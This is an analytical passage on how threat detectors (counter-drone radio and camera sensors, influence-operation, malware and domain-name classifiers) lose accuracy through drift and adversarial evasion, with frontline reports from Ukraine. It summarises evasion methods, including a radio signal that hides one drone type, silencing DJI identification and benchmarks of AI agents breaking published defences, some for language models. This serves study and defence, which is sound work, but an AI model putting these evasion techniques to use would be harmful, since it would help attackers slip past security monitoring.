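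The COURAGEOUS trials, in Greece, Belgium and Spain, were harder than the one in Oslo. They included homebuilt drones, and police units made unannounced free flights to add erratic movement. Outsiders can read the method but not the results, because the project treats performance data as security-sensitive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *New CWA for monitoring the misuse of drones* (2024), the method covers only detection, tracking and identification. Project members call this limit "highly artificial", since buyers also want to stop drones. INTERPOL did test jammers. Seven of nine broke the pilot's control at distances between 300 and 1,000 metres, one failed, and the organisers disqualified another for jamming GPS.

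CWA 18150 has ten standard scenarios, such as a drone carrying contraband into a prison. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EU standardisation committee issues draft C-UAS agreement for public comment*, the drafters analysed 823 drone incidents from around the world. The project also reviewed more than 200 incidents in Europe, and only 5% of the reports indicated that a working detection system was present. The scenarios therefore mostly reflect how people fly when there is no detector to avoid. They are a sensible basis for buying a first detector, but the same people may fly differently once they know it is there.

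There is less public information about military trials. Belgium's Royal Military Academy organised the trial at the barracks, but the scenarios were designed for civilian security forces. NATO's annual TIE exercises have a different purpose, which is to get various counter-drone systems to work together.

### Benchmarks and unfamiliar drones

A benchmark test costs less than a field trial. Researchers train a detector on part of a shared collection of recordings and test it on the rest. The scores can be close to perfect. *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool for Analyzing Drone Signatures* (2025) cites detection accuracy of up to 100% on one collection of drone radio signals and over 99% on another.

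Some of these scores depend on how hard the task is. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, lists a radio method that scored 99.7% with two classes and 46.8% with ten, although a different method reached 99.5% with ten. It also lists two camera-based detectors that scored 0.964 and 0.934 on the same collection of images. Their developers split the images differently for training, so the difference in scores may be meaningless.

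Putting pieces of the same recording in both the training and test data also inflates scores. Shulman worked out that this inflation should be worst when there are few recordings compared with the number of features the program measures, because the program can then memorise the recordings most easily. The inflation eases as recordings are added.

New drone models are a separate problem because an ordinary classifier labels every drone as one of the types it was trained on. Liu (2026) points out in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* that most radio methods do not allow for unknown types. Liu's system separates unfamiliar signals from familiar ones, then groups the unfamiliar ones into new types. It detected unknown drones effectively in a test with 18 known and 6 unknown classes.

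Other researchers have had similar success. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports tests on 25 drone types, with 95.1% accuracy when every type was known and 96.1% when some were not. Some earlier methods became worse at recognising known drones when they were designed to notice unknown ones, but this method largely avoided that problem. A radio detector designed to handle unknown types can therefore keep working when a new model comes on the market.

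The evidence is weaker for deliberately altered drones. The unknown types in these tests were ones the researchers had kept out of the training data, and nobody had designed them to look like background radio. A detector that mistakes one drone for another still raises an alarm, so an adversary would try to make the detector classify the drone as background, which raises no alarm. Radio benchmarks also exclude drones that transmit nothing.

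### Attackers who study the detector

Research on image classifiers showed early on how misleading a weak test can be. These classifiers can make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Many researchers proposed defences and published tests in which they worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen of these defences and broke all of them. The original researchers had tried to test against adaptive attackers, but their attacks were too weak, because each defence needed an attack designed for it and the people who build a defence are rarely the ones most determined to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in twelve defences for language models and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

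Those defences ran on computers, where an attacker controls the input completely. A drone's signal travels through the air, where echoes and timing errors could spoil a carefully designed change. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack would still work after being transmitted over the air. They trained five neural networks to find four types of drone in images of the radio spectrum. They designed an additional radio signal to hide one drone type while leaving the others detectable.

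The team first mixed this signal into recordings on a computer, under several assumptions about what the attacker knew. The table gives the results for one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom. The scores are average precision, which is the area under a plot of precision against detection rate. A perfect score is 1, and each score is a mean over the five networks.

| What the attacker could study | Mean average precision |
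|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 |
| No attack, but random noise added | 0.95 |
| The detector itself | 0.03 |
| Stand-ins for all five network designs | 0.35 |
| A stand-in for the detector's own design | 0.49 |
| Stand-ins for the other four designs only | 0.52 |

Random noise made no difference, so the loss came from the signal's design, not its power. Results for the other three drones varied more. With stand-ins for all five designs, the mean score was 0.33 for the Mavic Air and 0.41 for the Matrice 600, but 0.62 for the Mavic Pro, which two of the networks still detected with scores of 0.90 or more.

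Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the signal over the air, again using the version built with stand-ins for all five network designs. They report these results only for the Mavic 2 Zoom, at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiver. The networks missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of its signals without the attack, and between 71.5% and 100% with it. Averaged over the five networks and three distances, the detection rate fell from 97% to 4%.

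This is worse than one might expect from the average precision of 0.35 on the recordings. Part of the difference is probably because average precision covers every threshold, while the over-the-air test used only one. A lower threshold might recover some detections, but it would usually also cause more false alarms.

The networks still detected the other three drones. They missed 1% to 15% of those signals before the attack and 3% to 18% during it, so an operator who checked the system with an ordinary drone would conclude that it was working.

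The experiment took place in an office with drones sitting idle on the ground, and the attacked drone stayed on one radio channel. It shows that the attack can survive transmission over a few metres, but not whether it would work for a drone flying a kilometre away. It also doesn't show whether a retrained detector would recover, because the researchers did not update the detectors. They suggest training on attacked signals or looking for unusual radio activity as possible defences.

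Camera detectors have the same kind of weakness. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, printed a pattern on a shirt to hide its wearer from a widely used image detector. It succeeded 74% of the time on a computer and 57% of the time in physical tests, whereas an earlier printed pattern succeeded 18% of the time. The test used people rather than drones, and a drone far from the camera has little visible surface for a pattern. The success rate was lower in physical tests than on a computer, but the difference went the other way in the radio experiment, so a result from a simulation could be too high or too low.

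### Simulated influence operations

None of those experiments let the defender respond, but *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* did. This study of influence campaigns, whose retrained attackers were discussed earlier with the mathematical models, also measured both ordinary drift and adaptation with the same detectors, which is rare.

The researchers used 20 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to state-backed operators and released between October 2018 and February 2021, 12 for training and eight for testing. They also built agents that simulated operators by choosing the emotion, type and timing of each post. Some agents started by copying real campaigns. Others had first learned to attract reactions from readers, or to evade a separate detector. The agents and detectors then took turns training against each other.

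The table gives macro-F1 scores on these tests for six published detectors and for the detector that the researchers trained against the whole range of agents. Half of the test accounts belonged to operations, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Test data | Six published detectors, range | Their mean | Detector trained on adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar campaigns | 0.83–0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
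| Later campaigns by a known actor | 0.57–0.83 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Campaigns by an unseen actor | 0.44–0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Later campaigns by an unseen actor | 0.37–0.72 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Agents that began by copying campaigns | 0.31–0.63 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Agents that first learned to attract reactions | 0.49–0.79 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Agents that first learned to evade a detector | 0.21–0.60 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

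Much of the loss happened without any adaptation to these detectors. The mean fell from 0.88 on familiar campaigns to 0.61 on archived campaigns by an unseen actor, whose operators could not have been responding to detectors trained later. Against the most evasive agents it fell to 0.40. More than half of the total drop of 0.48 could therefore come from meeting a new actor, so comparing only the familiar campaigns with those agents could overstate the effect of adaptation. The split is rough, because real campaigns and simulated agents differ in other ways too.

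A detector's rank on familiar data was also a poor predictor of its rank in other tests. BERT, a language model that classified accounts by their text, scored 0.88 on familiar campaigns, while a detector based on how posts spread scored 0.86. BERT scored lower than that detector in all six other tests.

The last column calls for caution because its detector had already trained against the agents in the last three rows. The researchers therefore froze it and trained new agents to evade it, which gave the miss rates of 18% to 23% reported earlier. They did the same with a detector trained only on the twelve archived campaigns, and its miss rate rose from 28–46%, depending on the type of agent, to 52–81%.

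Training against simulated attackers also improved detection of real accounts. The researchers tested both detectors on an archive of accounts linked to Russian military intelligence, with each set to a 10% false-alarm rate. The detector trained only on archived campaigns caught 42% of the accounts, and the one trained against simulated attackers caught 73%. This is stronger evidence than success against simulated attackers, because the researchers did not design how these accounts behaved. It also suggests that defenders can prepare for some changes before they happen.

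A 10% false-alarm rate is still far too high for searching a whole platform. If one account in a thousand belonged to an operation, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be part of one. But the harmless accounts in the test matched the operations in topic and activity, so random users might trigger fewer false alarms.

Agents trained only to attract reactions became easier to catch, because they learned the fast, emotional posting that had exposed earlier campaigns. A fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. When the researchers rewarded agents for both reach and evasion, two of the three types lost 12 percentage points of their gains in survival, and the third lost 3. Real operators also want an audience, so an experiment that rewards only evasion probably exaggerates how evasive they will be.

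### AI systems that do the adapting

The simulated operators were AI systems that adapted without human guidance. New agents pushed the miss rate above 50% after 14 to 41 rounds of training against the detector trained only on archived campaigns. None did so within 100 rounds against the detector trained on the full range of agents. Once someone has built such a simulation, adaptation depends more on computing time than on human skill.

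Building the attack is harder. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could on their own break published defences against adversarial examples, which is normally work for specialists. The strongest combination of AI agents broke 87% of defences that resembled homework exercises, but only 37% of those from real research projects.

Results from two Anthropic models show how different the two tasks are. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but on the real defences they broke 13% and 30%. Sonnet 3.5, the older model, could handle the idea of an attack nearly as well but was much worse at applying it to the untidy code of a research project.

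Models released since these tests are far better at long programming tasks, so 37% should be treated as a lower bound. The benchmark also covers only part of what an adversary has to do. AI reduces the expertise and time that adaptation takes, but an adversary whose model can rewrite an attack on a published defence still needs information about a detector whose code is secret, and someone still has to fly the drone.

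### Whether laboratory attackers are realistic

A common objection to adaptive tests is that real attackers work under much harder conditions than researchers. Researchers can study the detector or a close copy, try as many times as they like and lose nothing when they fail. A smuggler who flies a drone into a prison may lose the drone on each failed attempt and never find out which sensor detected it. On this view, almost no real attacker could cause a drop from 97% to 4%.

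In the experiment by Gazit and colleagues, an attack with access to the detector lowered its average precision from 0.94 to 0.03. Without any copy of the detector's design, the attack relied on stand-in models and lowered average precision to 0.52. Losing access therefore removed about half of the effect, but the detector still performed much worse than its fixed test would suggest. The second result may overstate what an outsider could do, because the stand-ins had learned from the same collection of recordings as the detector. An attacker with different equipment and no such recordings would probably do less damage.

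The simulated influence operators had less information in one respect, since they could see whether the detector was still monitoring an account but not its internal scores or threshold. The six published detectors in the table were also less accurate against agents that had never trained against them. An attacker who learns to evade one detector can apparently evade others that rely on similar signs.

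It is harder to judge whether real attackers could make repeated attempts. Each round of training used up a batch of simulated accounts, and a real operator would lose many accounts to bans. Some operators have enough accounts to continue despite such losses. One Chinese campaign in Twitter's archive had 23,750. A person with two drones cannot experiment in the same way, although people who sell evasion methods could spread the cost over many customers. Real adversaries may also have more time than researchers do, and malware writers have had years.

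Laboratory tests usually evaluate one detector alone, which is quite realistic for products that rely on a single detection technology. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* reviewed 144 counter-drone products and found that 53% did so. A well-protected site might combine radar, radio receivers and cameras, so that hiding from one sensor would not be enough.

The objection is strongest on the question of how many attackers will bother to adapt. In the European incidents that the COURAGEOUS project reviewed, 55% involved people who often broke the rules but did not necessarily mean harm. Criminals accounted for 25% and terrorists for 10%. Suppose, as an illustration, that only the criminals and terrorists adapt, and that their drones become as hard to detect as the one in the office experiment. The mixture formula then gives an overall detection rate of 0.65 × 97% + 0.35 × 4%,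 or about 64%. Nearly all the drones that the detector still catches would belong to people who were not trying to hide, which the moderate decline in the overall rate does not show.

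## Tests on archived data in order of time

The attackers in laboratory tests are researchers or their software. To see how detectors perform against real criminals over several years, researchers can train a detector on archived malware and harmless programs up to a certain date, then test it on those from each later month or year. Performance declines steeply in these tests, but they provide limited evidence of how much of the decline comes from adaptation.

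### Keeping the future out of the training data

Malware researchers have often split their archives at random instead. Malware comes in families, groups of related programs that share code, and a random split puts some members of almost every family into the training data. This inflates scores much as mixing pieces of the same drone recording does. In use, a detector would have to detect families that first appeared after it was trained.

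Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a fair replay:

- Every program in the training data is older than every program in the test data.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless programs date from the same time. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old programs from new ones, for instance by functions that a later version of Android introduced.
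- The share of malware in the test matches the share in the real world. Estimates for Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%.

Breaking the third rule can hide a detector's failure. Pendlebury and colleagues trained the MaMaDroid detector on apps from 2014, 90% of them malicious, and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. The 0.96 was barely better than the 0.95 that a program would have scored by calling every app malicious.

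### Area under time

A replay produces a series of scores, one for each test period. Pendlebury and colleagues condense the series into a single number, the area under time (AUT). If f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_N are the scores in N equally spaced periods, then:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores, which is the area under the line that joins them on a graph. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive periods. The three averages are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. They add up to 2.10, so the AUT is 2.10/3, or 0.70.

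A detector that scored 0.7 throughout would have the same AUT, and so would one with the same four scores in reverse order, improving from 0.5 to 0.9. AUT also depends on the length of the test. The first two periods of the example alone give an AUT of 0.85. AUT works well for comparing detectors on the same archive over the same dates, but most other purposes require the whole curve.

### How far Android detectors fall

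Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same study, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. In the time-ordered tests, both teams trained their detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from all the later years. Drebin, the best known of these detectors, adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests. DeepDrebin gives the same features to a neural network, and MaMaDroid classifies apps by which of their functions call which others.

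| Archive | Detector | F1 on random splits | F1 in order of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Drift probably explains only part of each gap, because the detectors trained on nine tenths of the archive in the random tests but on only one year of apps in the time-ordered tests.

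The replays also differed in which detector did best. In the two-year test, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64 against Drebin's 0.58, although Drebin did better in the first few months. In the four-year test, Drebin did better overall. Kan and colleagues had also cut the number of features from more than two million to 10,000, so the length of the test may not be the only reason for the change.

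Tests on newer apps show a similar decline. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on an archive of 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The mean F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 80.4 in the first month after training, but the average over three years, calculated as an AUT, was 26.7. A random forest had the highest first-month score, 83.3, but the lowest three-year average, 23.5. The detector with the lowest first-month score, 76.8, had the highest three-year average, 36.0.

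*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) covers the longest period of any of these tests, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of detector on each year's apps and tested them on the other years. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew, and it fell most for detectors trained on apps from 2008 to 2011. Training on all the earlier years reduced the loss, but accuracy was still lower than when detectors were trained and tested on apps from the same year. The older examples may have reduced accuracy because those apps were no longer in use.

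### Machine-generated domain names

Some malware uses a domain-generation algorithm, which produces long lists of domain names, to contact its operators. The operators need to register only a few of these names, so blocking any single one achieves little. Defenders therefore train detectors to recognise machine-generated names.

In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained eleven existing and new detectors on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025. The table gives results for a neural network from 2016 and for their own detector, also called DRIFT.

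| Year | Missed by 2016 network | False alarms, 2016 network | Missed by DRIFT | False alarms, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 8.1% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 8.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 2023 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| 2025 | 10.6% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The detection rate fell far less than one might expect from the Android results. After six years, the 2016 network still caught 89% of the machine-generated names. Names from families absent from the training data were harder to detect. DRIFT missed 14.4% of them, compared with about 5% of all machine-generated names in the test.

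False alarms grew faster than misses. Criminals contributed little to the rise in false alarms because they don't choose the names of legitimate websites. For example, DRIFT flagged the harmless name *jgpnis*, an abbreviation for the public transport service in Niš, Serbia. If one name in a thousand were machine-generated, the precision of the 2016 network would have fallen from 3.9% in 2020 to 1.2% in 2025. If only misses had increased, its precision in 2025 would still have been 3.8%.

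However, the jump in 2024 may partly reflect a change in how the researchers collected the names. The number of malware families in their archive rose from 81 to 148 that year. They also collected fewer harmless names each year, down from 15.6 million in 2022 to 4.7 million in 2023 and 1.9 million in 2024, after one of the two popularity lists that supplied them closed. A smaller and different sample of websites could raise the false-alarm rate even if naming habits had stayed the same.

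### A decline without an adversary

Household devices such as smart speakers are a useful control because they are not built to evade identification. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, recorded the internet traffic of 21 types of device in a laboratory from October 2021 to December 2023. They trained a random forest on the first three months to tell the devices apart by features such as the size and timing of data packets. Its F1, averaged over the devices, was 0.974 on held-out traffic from the same months.

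The researchers then left this detector unchanged for two years. Its scores began to fall around mid-2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. It continued to recognise six of the devices about as well as before, but became worse at recognising eleven. For the other four, it got worse and then improved, in at least one case because the device's behaviour had changed in a way that happened to fit what the detector had learned.

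The sharpest fall Azizi and colleagues describe happened to a detector they were already retraining every week. Its F1 for one smart speaker, the Google Nest Mini, fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in one week at the end of July 2022, and was 0.389 a week later. The researchers attribute such changes in general to firmware updates, other software changes and new operating conditions, but they don't identify the cause of this one.

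The researchers picked the Nest Mini because its score had dropped, so it isn't typical of the 21 devices. Telling one smart speaker from another is also a different task from finding malware. Even so, ordinary change more than halved the Nest Mini's score in a week. If a malware detector's score fell that much that quickly, its operators would probably suspect an attack.

### Separating adaptation from drift

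A sudden fall is therefore weak evidence of adaptation, so researchers have tried to separate adaptation from other causes, for example by sorting changes by kind. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviour becomes more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviour itself changes. This distinction helps to decide how to repair a detector, but either kind of drift can occur with or without adaptation. Criminals who return to an old method because a detector is bad at spotting it cause data drift, and a firmware update can cause concept drift with no criminal involved.

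A second approach is to track harmless cases alongside threats. Lee and colleagues had dated examples of both, and their false-alarm figures show how many errors can come from changes in the harmless cases alone. The reason misses increased is less clear. Some of the newer machine-generated names were pronounceable and seemed designed to look human-made, but a new family can also use a different naming scheme just because a different programmer wrote it.

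Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. Malware authors have good reason to evade detectors in all three cases, so changes in Android itself may explain much of the faster decline there. This evidence is weak, though, because the detectors and archives also differed.

A more direct method is to attack detectors of different ages. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* did this by making small artificial changes to the test data in its replay. Accuracy under attack fell further below its same-year level as the gap between training and testing grew, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76 (1 would be a perfect match). At first sight, this suggests that drift makes detectors easier to evade.

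But accuracy under attack also falls when a detector becomes less accurate on unaltered apps. In the tests that used records of how apps behaved while running, the attack changed only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct verdicts. The correlations there were still 0.56 and 0.68, so they must almost entirely reflect this ordinary decline. In the tests that used the permissions and similar features that apps declare, the attack changed about 20% of correct verdicts, so these results are better evidence of a link. But the researchers altered only lists of features and did not check whether a working app could have the altered features.

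McFadden and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They built a program that learns by trial and error how to alter malicious apps so that detectors classify them as harmless. It had 20 attempts per app and received only the detector's verdicts. The researchers tested it only on malware that every detector caught in its original form, so the results exclude apps that a detector would have missed anyway. The program evaded detection with 70% of the malware from the year of the detectors' training data, 79% from one year later, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later. As the detectors aged, drift had apparently reduced their margin for error, even on malware that they still caught in its original form.

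If drift makes evasion easier, a decline in performance cannot be divided neatly between drift and evasion, because some misses occur only when both are present. In such cases, an outdated detector might still have caught the original app, and a newly trained one might have caught the altered version.

Archives also don't show which defence a criminal was trying to beat. Drebin was a research project, and malware authors in 2016 had far more reason to worry about commercial antivirus products and app store checks. Their efforts to evade those could have lowered Drebin's score as a side effect. McFadden and colleagues think malware drift is at least partly linked to evasion, which seems right, but nobody has yet reliably measured how much of it is.

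### What retraining recovers

To counter the decline, McFadden and colleagues kept training the detectors on new examples, adding 400 labelled apps each month, chosen because the detector was unsure about them. They also tried hardening, which means training a detector on malware that a simulated attacker has altered. The table gives the average results for the seven detectors over three years. One attacker had full access to the detector, and the other saw only its verdicts.

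| Treatment after the first training | F1 over time (0–100) | Evasion, full access | Evasion, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| New labels every month | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then new labels every month | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then new labels and newly altered malware every month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

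Monthly labels raised the average F1 from 26.7 to 49.8, but both attackers still got most malware past the detectors. The detectors learned about new apps from these labels, but none of those apps contained the attackers' alterations. Hardening protected against the attackers but barely slowed the ordinary decline. Hardened detectors lost some of this protection when they were updated with only ordinary new labels. Keeping both benefits required including newly altered malware in each update.

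Real attackers might do better or worse than these. If criminals used such alterations widely, some altered apps would turn up among the 400 that analysts label each month, and ordinary retraining would help more than it does in the table. But the attackers in the table learned their methods at the start and never learned new ones, as real attackers might. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the available alterations. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one that could use them all.

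*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a Windows malware detector designed to cope with drift. The researchers updated it each month with 500 labelled programs and tested it on the next month's malware, from August to December 2024. The malware changed quickly, with between 27% and 50% of each month's families absent the month before. July was compared with May because the researchers left out June.

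An attacker with full access to the detector evaded it every time. A more realistic attacker, who altered working programs and saw only the detector's scores, succeeded 13% of the time. The same method had evaded an older kind of detector more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the updated detector's design, which converts each program into an image and is not very sensitive to small local changes. Retraining may explain little of the difference.

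Hardening this detector against one attack did not reliably protect it against the other. One version of the hardening took 46 minutes per monthly update and cut the realistic attacker's success rate to 5%. A more thorough version took more than 18 hours and cut the rate to 3%, but it made the detector much worse at catching unaltered malware.

These results do not account for changes in harmless software. Li and colleagues had no dates for their 16,000 harmless programs, so they assumed that such programs do not change over time. The domain-name results suggest that this assumption could hide a serious rise in false alarms.

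### The cost of labels

This retraining depends on someone to identify which new examples are threats. For malware, an analyst takes the program apart by hand or runs it in isolation and watches what it does. If each of the 400 apps a month took an hour, labeling them would occupy two or three full-time analysts. Li and colleagues chose 500 labels because with fewer, the detector could keep false alarms low only with a threshold so high that it flagged almost nothing.

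In the household study, Azizi and colleagues retrained their detector every week on all the new traffic. This almost eliminated the decline but required about 33,000 labelled records a week. When they instead labelled only the records that looked unlike anything in the training data, which made up 2.66% of the traffic, the average F1 was 0.917. The Nest Mini's score collapsed in this test because the selected records covered only some of the speaker's new behaviour.

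Choosing records to label at random worked surprisingly well. Labelling a random 0.1% of the traffic, or about 33 records a week, gave an average F1 of 0.897, compared with 0.885 for labelling the same number of records with the least certain predictions. A random sample includes records that the detector misclassifies with high confidence, which selection by uncertainty leaves out.

### Labels that arrive late or never

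Replays make retraining look easier than it is because the labels are already in the archive. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an earlier finding that antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. Their rules order the apps by date but not the verdicts, so a detector in a replay can train on an app from December 2014 with a label that antivirus companies may not have agreed on until late 2015.

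In the earlier example of a spreading variant, the variant grew from 5% to 95% of threats in six months. A defender who waited a year for settled labels would finish retraining after nearly every attacker had switched. Early verdicts would allow faster retraining, but more of them would be wrong, probably most often for the new malware that matters most for retraining.

Some threats never get labeled. Analysts mostly examine what a detector flags, so they learn of a missed threat only if something else reveals it. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 threats, and the defender later discovers a fifth of the 100 misses. The records then contain 900 catches and 20 misses, a detection rate of 98%. The attackers adapt, and the detector catches only 500 of the next 1,000 threats. If the defender still discovers a fifth of the misses, the recorded rate is 83%. If the new method is also harder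 to notice afterward and the defender discovers only one miss in twenty, the recorded rate is 95%, just three points lower than before, although the true rate has fallen from 90% to 50%.

Threats that nobody discovers can also make the next round of training less reliable. If the defender labels everything unreported as harmless, the missed threats enter the training data as harmless examples, and the updated detector learns to let them through.

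Research archives have the same weakness. Pendlebury and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. They counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the archive. Malware that every product missed was therefore labeled harmless, and if a detector flagged it in the replay, the researchers would have counted a false alarm. The archive of domain names has a similar gap because it covers only algorithms that analysts have already reverse-engineered.

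Nobody knows how much malware goes unrecognised by every antivirus product, but there are signs that it would be difficult to detect. McFadden and colleagues normally counted an app as malware if two antivirus products flagged it. When they required four, the detectors' error rate on malware from 2022 fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. Malware that more products recognise is evidently easier for machine-learning detectors too, so malware that no product recognises is probably the hardest.

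Random checks could find some of the missing cases, as they did for household devices, but they work badly when threats are rare. If one case in a thousand is a threat and the detector misses half of them, about one unflagged case in 2,000 is a missed threat. An analyst who checked 400 unflagged cases a month would find one every five months on average. In Axelsson's example of a computer installation, where two events in 100,000 were break-ins, the same analyst would find one about every 20 years.

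How many misses are discovered therefore depends largely on what the threat does after it gets past the detector. A customer may notice fraud on a bank statement, and an attack drone is obvious as soon as it reaches its target. Spyware that works as intended and drones that only take pictures may never be discovered.

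## Reports from the front line on drones that radio detectors miss

Soldiers in Ukraine often learn that a detector has missed an attack drone when it explodes near them. Their reports describe how drone pilots on both sides have responded to radio detection and jamming since 2022, but rarely how many drones the detectors missed. Many of the receivers at the front are simple devices without machine learning. The reports are still relevant to machine-learning detectors, because neither kind of receiver can detect a drone that has stopped transmitting.

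### The AeroScope receiver

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many of the drones at the front were consumer models from the Chinese company DJI. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) puts DJI's share of the world market for ready-made drones at 70–80%. Since 2017, DJI had sold a receiver called AeroScope, which picks up an identification signal that DJI drones broadcast. The latest version could identify up to 50 DJI models and recorded the positions of both the drone and its pilot.

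Ukrainian officials believed that Russian troops were using AeroScope receivers to find drone pilots and shell them. In March 2022 they asked DJI to block this, and the company answered that the function could not be turned off. According to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022), programmers released software in early May that did turn the signal off, and Ukrainian pilots began using it and similar programs. This was clearly adaptation, since pilots had no reason to silence the signal except to hide from the receiver. But by about June, DJI had ended this easy fix for new drones, which were arriving with built-in software that kept the signal on.

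In October 2022, a spokesperson for a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit told C4ISRNET that Russian troops with AeroScopes were still finding the unit's pilots, sometimes within five or six minutes. It is unclear how many pilots the receivers exposed, either before or after May.

Ukrainian units had AeroScopes too, and some stopped working properly early in the war. Ukrainians suspected DJI of limiting them on purpose. sUAS News' *Has DJI throttled Aeroscope in Ukraine?* (2022) reported that a DJI spokesperson denied this and said some units were malfunctioning. A quiet receiver could mean an empty sky, a silenced drone or a broken receiver. DJI later stopped making AeroScopes, and the controversies around the product were quite likely part of the reason, according to DroneDJ's *DJI halts production of its AeroScope drone detection product* (2023).

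### New frequencies and video links

Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by a live video feed. An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link for commands and another for video. A jammer drowns out a link by transmitting noise on the same frequency, and a detector has to monitor that frequency to pick up the drone. Pilots who change frequency to escape jammers can therefore also evade detectors, even without intending to.

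In *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*, Altman (2025) interviewed a drone battalion commander from Ukraine's Azov Brigade, call sign Yas. Yas said Russian troops learned to jam the battalion's control channel and quickly spread the method through their army. When the battalion moved to other frequencies, the Russians learned to jam those too. The same thing happened with the video links.

Operators can usually restore a detector after this kind of change by adding the new band or recording the new signal, much as researchers restore a malware detector with fresh labels. But each update takes time, and the drones have often changed again by the time it is finished.

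Enemy jamming was also only one reason drones failed. Yas put the chance of a radio-controlled drone reaching its target as low as 30%, and blamed overcrowded frequencies as well as Russian jamming. Units on both sides often jam their own drones by accident, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025). A defender who credits electronic warfare (the jamming, deceiving and locating of radio equipment) with every fallen drone will therefore overestimate its success.

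### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so jamming has no effect. There is also no radio signal to reveal the drone or its pilot, as the analyst Noah Sylvia pointed out in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024). The Kyiv Independent described the radio detectors that units carry to warn of FPV drones as useless against these models. Some early models still emitted some radio signals, which Yas's battalion had to deal with itself because the manufacturers had not understood the problem.

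Ukrainian developers showed fibre-optic drone flights to their military in 2022, long before the technology spread, but commanders weren't interested. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat*, one developer said that a 10-kilometre spool then cost about $3,000, nearly ten times as much as an ordinary FPV drone.

When fiber-optic drones were first used depends on what one counts. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* mentions sporadic use in 2022, and Altman dates the start of Russian use to the spring of 2024. Russian sources date the first combat flight of the Knyaz Vandal, the first model Russia fielded in large numbers, to 13 August 2024. That flight took place in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just entered. Ukrainian troops recorded their first cases in the neighbouring Sumy region that autumn, according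 to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*.

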